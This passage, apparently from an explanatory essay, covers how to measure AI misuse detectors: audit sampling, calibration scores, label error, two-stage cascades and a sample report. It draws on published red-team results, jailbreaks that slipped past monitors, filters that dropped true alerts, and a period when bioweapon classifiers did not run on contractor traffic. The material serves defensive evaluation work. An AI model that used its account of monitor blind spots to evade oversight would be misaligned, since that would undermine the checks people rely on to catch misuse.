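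Suppose the audit finds 8 misses among the suspicious exchanges and none among the others. The developer would estimate 16 misses and a detection rate of 83%, close to the truth. But reviewers have read only 7,500 of the other 994,500 exchanges, so by the rule of three, there could still be about 400 misses in that group. The detection rate could therefore be as low as 16%, compared with 21% for a random audit that finds no misses. Sampling by score band improves the estimate, but it leaves fewer reviews to rule out misses that the ranking model can't recognise.

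### Weights in the Brier score

The same weights give an estimate of the Brier score. If reviewers read exchange i with probability p_i, its score is x_i and its label is y_i, then

estimated total squared error = Σ (x_i − y_i)² / p_i

where the sum covers the exchanges that reviewers read. Detector A's flags have a weight of 1, because reviewers read all of them. In Murphy's split, the size of each group becomes the sum of its weights, and the harmful share becomes a weighted share, as when a developer reweights a test set.

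The next table shows how detector A's results depend on the number of misses.

| Misses among unflagged exchanges | Total squared error | DSC | UNC | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.2 | 12.8 | 80.0 | 16% |
| 16 (the audit's estimate) | 83.2 | 12.8 | 96.0 | 13% |
| 20 (the truth) | 87.2 | 12.8 | 100.0 | 12.8% |
| 300 (the limit from a clean random audit) | 367.2 | 12.7 | 379.9 | 3.3% |

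DSC barely changes, because nearly all of it comes from the 500 flagged exchanges, which reviewers have already read. A developer can therefore know detector A's discrimination quite precisely without knowing how much misuse it misses. Each extra miss adds about 1 to both the total and UNC, so the skill score falls.

MCB stays below 0.1 in every row, even though 300 misses would mean that detector A's low score of 0.00002 was 15 times too low. The log score is much more sensitive to this error, because its miscalibration part would rise from zero to about 530, more than detector A's total log score of 456 on the million exchanges.

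### Other ways to find harmful cases

A second detector can find some of the first one's misses, but not those it also misses. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals in two rounds and counting how many are caught both times. A developer can estimate the number of harmful exchanges the same way, using two detectors. Suppose reviewers read everything that detector A or detector B flags, and find that A caught 80 harmful exchanges, B caught 90, and 72 were caught by both. The estimated total is 80 × 90 / 72 = 100.

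This estimate is correct only if the detectors catch harmful exchanges independently. If both catch the obvious ones and miss the subtle ones, they might catch 78 of the same exchanges. The estimated total would then be only 92, the same number the detectors found between them, so it would seem that nothing was left to find. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a similar difficulty in medical trials that compare several screening tests, where patients who test positive are more likely to get the definitive check.

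Published incidents are a selective sample of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic said these cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found (Ortutay, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). In one, its systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Adding successful detections like this one to a test set would make the detection rate look too high. Incidents that victims or police report would include some misses, but mostly those that led to visible harm.

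Counts of enforcement actions don't help much either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. Wei and colleagues explain that such counts are hard to interpret because a rise could mean more violations, better detection or a change in policy.

Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, can supply harmful requests whose labels are known in advance. Sending these requests through the live system also tests parts that a test of the detector alone would leave out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) discusses Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, in which a second stage filters the alerts before staff review about 50 agent runs a week. The filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the true alerts. Staff who read only the remaining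 alerts would not see the true ones that were removed.

Red-team tests may underestimate the share of misuse a detector catches if the testers are skilled and know the detector's weaknesses, or overestimate it if they write blunt requests.

### A small rate of label error

All these methods depend on correct labels, and they are very sensitive to labeling mistakes when misuse is rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged exchanges would contain about 10 false labels and 0.2 real misses. Scaling these counts up to all unflagged exchanges would give an estimate of about 1,020 misses and a detection rate of 7%.

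Labelling all million exchanges wouldn't solve the problem. About 1,000 harmless exchanges would be wrongly labelled harmful, ten times the number that really are harmful. Detector A's total squared error would then appear to be about 1,087 instead of 87.2, because the detector gave nearly all of the mislabelled exchanges a score close to zero.

Overlooking harmful exchanges matters much less than labeling harmless ones as harmful. If reviewers overlooked a tenth of the harmful exchanges they read, an audit of all unflagged traffic would find 18 misses instead of 20.

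A second reviewer can correct many false labels by reading only the exchanges labelled harmful, which adds about ten readings in the audit of 10,000. If the two reviewers made independent mistakes at a rate of 1 in 1,000, both would mislabel only one harmless exchange in a million. But mistakes often come from ambiguous exchanges, and both reviewers may mislabel the same one for the same reason. In those cases, a written definition of harm and more context would help more than a second reading.

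### The nuclear classifier test

A published test of a nuclear weapons classifier shows how little can be learned from a small set of synthetic cases. Anthropic developed the classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which supplied a list of warning signs. Anthropic generated "hundreds" of synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign, and the NNSA checked the classifier's results against the expected labels. The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

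Anthropic doesn't give the exact number of prompts. There were no false alarms, so all the errors were misses. They made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 81 were harmless, and the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 3.7% by the rule of three. The detection rate could be from about 91% to 97%.

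Even with 1,000 prompts, the upper limit on the false alarm rate would be about 1.1%, roughly 26 times detector A's rate. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges were harmful and the classifier's false alarm rate were at that limit, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic's conclusion that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussions was therefore stronger than the test could support.

The classifier soon raised false alarms on real traffic, flagging some conversations that discussed nuclear weapons only in connection with events in the Middle East. A later step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic concedes that its synthetic prompts were clear examples, while real conversations are often ambiguous.

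Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught deliberately concerning prompts written by red-teamers at the company who didn't know the classifier was running. This is better evidence that the deployed system works than the synthetic test is, but Anthropic doesn't report what share of these prompts the classifier caught or estimate how many harmful conversations it misses.

### Traffic that no detector reads

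Even a perfect detector misses all the misuse in traffic it isn't run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such gap, which Anthropic disclosed in a risk report in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

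A deployed system's overall detection rate is the detector's own rate multiplied by the share of harmful traffic it reads. If a tenth of harmful exchanges bypassed detector A, the overall rate would fall from 80% to 72%. An audit based on the detector's logs wouldn't reveal this, because the bypassed exchanges would have no chance of being selected, and no sampling weight can correct for that.

The gap was still open when Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", citing real-time classifiers among its protections. Anthropic has since revised that rating up to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist.

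To look for misuse after the fact, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 language model check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

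How reassuring this is depends on Sonnet 5's detection rate, which The Next Web doesn't report. If the model catches a share d of harmful transcripts and misses are independent, it would miss all H harmful transcripts with probability (1 − d)ᴴ. With a detection rate of 80%, finding none would make more than one harmful transcript unlikely, at the 95% level. With 20%, there could be as many as 13, and with 1%, about 300. Even 300 is a far tighter limit than a random audit could give. Reading 10,000 of the 133 million exchanges and finding nothing would still allow about 40,000 harmful ones.

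The red-teaming transcripts are a weaker point. Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its contractors, for example as a red-teamer, and their harmful requests would have looked like part of the job. Staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, so even if none of those 30 was real misuse, about 34 of the 378 could have been.

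## What should a report contain, and how should two detectors be compared?

Developers rarely publish enough results for a reader to work out how many true alerts, false alarms, misses and correct dismissals their misuse detectors produced. Different developers also leave out different figures, which makes their detectors hard to compare.

### What developers publish

In December 2025, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++ on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow" trial, which normally means that a system scores traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% reported for an earlier system in 2025. The improvement looks smaller in their own comparison of four systems, where the last-generation system refused 0.073% of production queries and two intermediate designs refused 0.038% and 0.036%,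 less than the final one.

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the researchers define it as the share of all queries refused, which is a flag rate, not a false alarm rate. Detector A has a flag rate of 0.05% and a false alarm rate of 0.042%, because 80 of its 500 flags are correct. When misuse is rare, a published flag rate is an approximate upper limit on the false alarm rate. It doesn't determine precision, because the flag rate could be 0.05% whether all the refusals were mistakes or all were correct.

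A detector's flag rate on public data is also a poor estimate of its flag rate on production traffic. The researchers set the thresholds of two earlier systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%.

The researchers had red-teamers attack each system to look for misses. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

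| | Vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The production system has the lowest rate, but the counts are small. If the production system were just as vulnerable as the last-generation system, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time. The rate also measures how often red-teamers find a new weakness, which is different from a miss rate, and it falls if they submit many weak queries.

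OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the product, gives results for two monitors that guard against biological weapons. A topic classifier passes anything related to biology to a reasoning model, which classifies it as dangerous or not. The topic classifier caught 96.0% of biology content with a precision of 73.7%, on a sample resembling production traffic with synthetic labels. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content with a precision of 64.7%, on test cases labelled by biology experts. These cases were deliberately hard and included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed.

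OpenAI's results don't include the share of dangerous cases in the hard test, so a reader can't calculate the false alarm rate. The reasoning model raised about 0.46 false alarms for each dangerous case. It therefore flagged 46% of the harmless cases if half of all cases were dangerous, but only about 5% if a tenth were.

OpenAI repeated these figures for GPT-5, which uses the same monitors, without new tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a similar pair of monitors for cyberattacks without giving error rates. It does include estimates of how common policy violations are, which developers rarely publish. OpenAI had GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in conversations typical of recent traffic, then labelled the new replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of replies wouldn't violate its harassment policy, so about 466 in a million would. Labelling errors alone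 could produce that number if the automatic system wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless replies as violations.

Kramár and colleagues measured false alarms and misses separately on nine test sets. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 11% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. It missed 2.4% of attacks that used existing jailbreaks and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. If 1 in 10,000 prompts were an attack, and the probe had the same false alarm rate as on ordinary prompts and the same 8.6% miss rate as on short attacks, its precision would be about 1.3%. These results informed the probes that Google deployed, but they don't show how often the deployed probes flag real traffic.

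For *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the biology software company LatchBio tested six publicly available guards on 33 red-team tasks with hidden biological risks and 40 routine research tasks. Llama Guard 4 caught the most red-team tasks, 25, but also flagged 22 of the routine ones. With so few tasks, its detection rate could be anywhere from 59% to 87% and its false alarm rate from 40% to 69%. LatchBio also concludes from an AUROC of 0.41 that Mistral's guard Shieldstral ranks tasks backwards, but a guard that guessed at random would score that low about one time in ten.

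Llama Guard 4 often flagged tasks under the wrong category. It used its indiscriminate weapons category 34 times on routine research and only 3 times on red-team tasks. A report should therefore state whether a flag in the wrong category counts as a catch.

The next table shows which figures a reader can take or calculate from these main results.

| | Flag rate on real traffic | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision |
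|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | 0.05% | at most about 0.05% | – | – |
| ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor | – | – | 16%, hard cases | 65%, hard cases |
| Selected Gemini probe | – | 0.7% to 11%, by test set | 2.4% to 42%, by test set | – |
| Llama Guard 4 | – | 55%, routine biology | 24%, red-team biology | 53%, test set |

### Why AUROC and DSC disagree

Which detector looks better can depend on the measure, even when the figures are complete. Detector B has the higher AUROC (0.95, against 0.90 for detector A), but detector A has the higher DSC (12.8, against 1.6 for detector B).

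For a detector that outputs only two scores, the AUROC is (1 + d − f) / 2, where d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Detector B's 10 extra catches raise d by 10 percentage points. Its 4,580 extra false alarms are spread over 999,900 harmless exchanges, so they raise f by less than half a percentage point and barely lower the AUROC.

Brier skill here is roughly the detection rate times the precision. With a UNC of 100, the DSC is therefore about 100 × 0.8 × 0.16 = 12.8 for detector A and 100 × 0.9 × 0.018 = 1.6 for detector B. B's DSC is lower because its extra false alarms cut its precision to about a ninth of A's.

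Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend DSC as an alternative to AUROC, partly because of the statistician David Hand's objection to AUROC. The AUROC of a calibrated detector amounts to an average loss over different cost thresholds, but the weight on each threshold depends on the detector's own scores. Comparing two detectors by AUROC therefore applies different assumptions about costs to each. Dimitriadis and colleagues found a strong association between AUROC and DSC in one forecasting contest, but the two measures can still disagree when events are very rare, as they do for detectors A and B.

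Detector B has the higher net benefit if one catch is worth more than 458 wasted reviews, so DSC doesn't prove that detector A is the better choice. Dimitriadis and colleagues suggest plotting each detector's average loss at every decision threshold, in what they call a Murphy curve. If one detector's curve is lower everywhere, that detector is at least as good under every proper score. The curves for detectors A and B cross at a threshold of 0.22%, so neither detector is better for every purpose.

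### Detection rates at low false alarm rates

A developer can report the detection rate at several fixed false alarm rates instead of AUROC. In the table, a developer whose detector exceeds the limit is assumed to act on a random share of its flags.

| Highest false alarm rate allowed | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 19% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 18% |
| 1% | 80% | 90% |

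Detector A is much better at a limit of 1,000 false alarms per million exchanges. The AUROC does not show this because it averages over all false alarm rates, including many that no developer would accept.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the detection rate at every false alarm rate, but a plot with linear axes squeezes the most important part, the low false alarm rates, against the left edge. If the horizontal axis is 10 centimetres long, rates below 0.1% take up only a tenth of a millimetre. On a logarithmic axis of the same length, running from 0.001% to 100%, each factor of ten gets 2 centimetres. A logarithmic vertical axis also helps to separate very low detection rates, but it puts 80% and 90% close together. A developer more interested in misses could plot the miss rate on the logarithmic vertical axis instead.

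Like the AUROC, the table and the plot leave out the base rate and calibration. The measurements also need many harmless cases. By the rule of three, a threshold set just above the highest score among 1,000 harmless exchanges could still have a false alarm rate of 0.3%.

The comparison also depends on the kind of harmless traffic used. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then compared how many attacks got past each one in a set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges. Their best probe almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which the shared WildChat limit didn't reveal.

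### Comparing two detectors on the same cases

Developers should run both detectors on the same exchanges and calculate the difference in score for each exchange. The Diebold–Mariano test, which economists use to compare forecasts, is based on the average difference divided by its standard error.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of counting with two detectors, that detectors A and B both catch 72 harmful exchanges, A alone catches 8, B alone catches 18, and both miss 2. B's total squared error is 11.2 higher than A's. If the developer had tested the detectors on separate samples of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 12.4, and the result would be inconclusive. Testing both on the same exchanges reduces the standard error to about 2.4. Most of the uncertainty in each total comes from how many harmful exchanges happen to be in the sample, and that largely cancels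 out when both totals come from the same sample.

| | Detector A | Detector B | B minus A, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared error | 87.2 | 98.4 | 11.2 (6.5 to 15.9) |
| Net benefit at a 0.1% threshold | 79.6 | 85.0 | 5.4 (−4.6 to 15.4) |
| Net benefit at a 1% threshold | 75.8 | 39.5 | −36.3 (−46.4 to −26.2) |

Detector A is clearly better on the Brier score and for a team with a threshold of 1%. Detector B's advantage at 0.1% could be due to chance. It depends on 18 exchanges that only B caught and 8 that only A caught, and if the detectors were equally good at finding misuse, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

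A developer can also get these intervals by resampling. An ordinary bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, and repeats this thousands of times. If the test set has few harmful cases, some samples will contain hardly any, and if it has only one, about 37% of the samples will contain none. A stratified bootstrap avoids this by drawing the harmful and harmless cases separately and keeping the number of each fixed. For detectors A and B, every sample would contain 100 harmful exchanges and 999,900 harmless ones. The developer scores both detectors on each sample and records the difference. The interval spans the middle 95% of these differences.

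Keeping the number of harmful cases fixed across resamples treats the base rate as known, so a report must state the uncertainty about the base rate separately. If a few people sent most of the harmful requests, the developer should resample people instead of exchanges. Resampling also can't reveal failures that the test never found. If a detector missed no harmful cases in the test, it misses none in any resample, so the interval for its miss rate has zero width. OpenAI similarly warns that its bootstrap intervals for model capabilities can be too narrow when a model almost always passes or fails.

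What the interval means also depends on what is resampled. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and resampled those training runs. Their selected probe beat the best design from an automated search in 51% of comparisons, so the two were practically equal. Resampling training runs tests whether one design would win again if both were retrained, but not whether it would win on new prompts.

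### When should miscalibration decide the choice?

An MCB–DSC plot makes it easier to compare many detectors. Dimitriadis and colleagues put miscalibration on the horizontal axis and discrimination on the vertical. A constant forecast at the base rate sits at the origin, and diagonal lines connect detectors with equal scores. Detectors above the diagonal through the origin score better than the constant forecast.

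Detector A would be at (0, 12.8), detector B at (0, 1.6), and A-prime at (273.8, 12.8). Recalibration moves a detector to the left, ideally without changing its height. It could therefore move A-prime, which is far below the diagonal, to detector A's position, but it could not raise detector B to that height.

A difference in MCB alone therefore shouldn't decide between two detectors if the developer can recalibrate them. With perfect recalibration, for instance, Trinity College Dublin's solar flare forecasts would have scored better than the Korean agency's.

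Choosing the lowest MCB can also mean choosing the worst forecast. Dimitriadis and Puke compared three models for forecasting the daily financial loss that would be exceeded on only 1% of days. The model with the lowest MCB had by far the lowest DSC and the worst overall score.

MCB should count when nobody will recalibrate the scores, for example when a company buys a guard and has no labelled traffic of its own. It should also count when the developer plans to use the probabilities for several actions with different probability thresholds. It shouldn't count for a fixed review queue, or when the difference in MCB between the detectors is no larger than the upward bias caused by having few harmful cases.

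Testing the components of the score separately can detect differences that a test of the total score misses. Dimitriadis and Puke compared inflation forecasts by professional economists with those of ordinary consumers. The economists had better average scores, but the differences were typically too small to rule out chance. Both groups were about equally well calibrated, but the economists discriminated significantly better. The tests rely on large-sample approximations, so they may be unreliable for a misuse evaluation with only a handful of harmful cases.

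### Exchanges, sessions and accounts

All of detector A's figures are for single exchanges, but a person planning an attack may need many. OpenAI expects that someone seeking a biological weapon would have to keep probing a model for weeks or months. The relevant miss rate then depends on how many attempts the person makes and what happens after one is flagged.

Suppose someone sends five harmful requests, and detector A has an independent 20% chance of missing each one. If a flag only blocks that one reply, the chance that at least one request gets through is 67%. If the developer closes the account at the first flag, the chance is 20%, because the first request has to get through. If the attack also needs three answers from the same account, its chance of success is 0.8%.

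Independence is a strong assumption, because an attacker who finds wording that evades the detector can reuse it. In the extreme case, detector A would miss every request from 20% of attackers and none from the others. It would then detect only 80% of attackers, instead of the 99.97% it would flag at least once in five requests if its misses were independent.

Red-team results are also weaker evidence when the attacks are related. OpenAI reports that testers on a public platform submitted 277 jailbreak reports in 28,367 attempts against GPT-5. OpenAI checked 60 of these reports and found that its output monitor would have blocked 58. OpenAI judged the other two to be grading errors. But the 60 came from only six kinds of jailbreak, so they are weaker evidence than 60 unrelated attacks.

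Counting by account instead of by exchange can also improve a detector's measured result. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that evaded all of OpenAI's protections. According to OpenAI, developing it would have triggered many flags and eventually a ban. Counting by account would therefore credit the detector with a catch even though it missed the exchange that used the finished jailbreak.

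False alarms also add up over an account. If an innocent user has 1,000 exchanges and false alarms are independent, detector A has a 34% chance of flagging at least one exchange. Requiring three flags before acting would reduce the chance of action against that user to 0.9%, while still catching 94% of people who send five harmful requests. In practice, false alarms probably cluster among people such as virologists and security engineers, who would reach three flags far more often.

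OpenAI uses account-level thresholds of this kind for cyber misuse, according to the GPT-5.4 card. But one account can belong to a company that serves many people, so OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user. Developers should also choose the unit before labelling, because a user could combine information from several sessions that look harmless separately, as OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5 card. A reviewer might then find no harmful exchange to label, even though the account is harmful.

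### Reporting a two-stage system

A report on a two-stage detector should give results for each stage and for the whole system. Suppose detector A had two stages, and the first escalated 55,000 of the million exchanges to the second. This is 5.5%, the same share as in Constitutional Classifiers++.

| | Exchanges received | Harmful ones received | Exchanges passed on or flagged | Harmful ones among them | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
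|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 1,000,000 | 100 | 55,000 | 95 | 95% | 5.5% |
| Second stage | 55,000 | 95 | 500 | 80 | 84% | 0.76% |
| Whole system | 1,000,000 | 100 | 500 | 80 | 80% | 0.042% |

The second stage's rates apply only to exchanges that the first stage escalates, where misuse is about 17 times as common as in all traffic. Because the developer measured the second detection rate on those exchanges, multiplying it by the first gives the correct total of 80%. If the developer had instead tested each stage on all 100 harmful exchanges, and the stages had caught 95 and 84, the cascade could catch anywhere from 79 to 84.

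The test must also use the same definition of a harmful case throughout. OpenAI's topic classifier catches 96.0% of biology content, but its contribution to the cascade depends on the share of dangerous content it escalates. The reasoning model's 83.8% comes from a different, harder set of cases, so multiplying the two figures would not give the detection rate of the whole system.

The final scores need their own calibration check. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give each escalated exchange a weighted combination of the probe's and classifier's scores, while other exchanges have only a probe score. A score of 0.01 may therefore correspond to different rates of misuse in the two groups. In the system built by Kramár and colleagues, the probe flags some cases without the language model being run, so a report would need to count those flags separately.

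### A sample report

Here is a report on detectors A, A-prime and B, beginning with the facts that apply to all three.

| | |
|---|---|
| Unit | One exchange |
| Test cases | 1,000,000 consecutive exchanges from real traffic |
| Base rate | 1 in 10,000 (100 harmful exchanges) |
| Thresholds, fixed before the test | 0.16 for A, 0.9 for A-prime, 0.018 for B |
| Source of labels | Reviewers read every exchange that any detector flagged and found 98 harmful ones. The other 2 are known only because the example is invented. |

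The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, and they assume independent exchanges and correct labels.

| | Detector A | A-prime | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms | 420 | 420 | 5,000 |
| Misses | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Correct dismissals | 999,480 | 999,480 | 994,900 |
| Miss rate | 20% (13% to 29%) | 20% (13% to 29%) | 10% (6% to 17%) |
| False alarm rate | 0.042% (0.038% to 0.046%) | 0.042% (0.038% to 0.046%) | 0.50% (0.49% to 0.51%) |
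| Precision | 16% (13% to 19%) | 16% (13% to 19%) | 1.8% (1.4% to 2.2%) |
| Total squared error | 87.2 | 361.0 | 98.4 |
| MCB | 0 | 273.8 | 0 |
| DSC | 12.8 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| UNC | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Brier skill | 12.8% | −261% | 1.6% |
| Log skill | 55% | −19% | 43% |
| Net benefit at 0.1% | 79.6 | 79.6 | 85.0 |
| Net benefit at 1% | 75.8 | 75.8 | 39.5 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
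| Net benefit at 50% | 0 | −340 | 0 |

A real developer wouldn't know about the 2 harmful exchanges that every detector missed. They would divide by the 98 that reviewers found and get a miss rate of 18% for detector A and 8% for detector B. A real report should therefore add an audit of unflagged exchanges and give the resulting range for the number of misses, with the miss rate, UNC and skill scores at each end.
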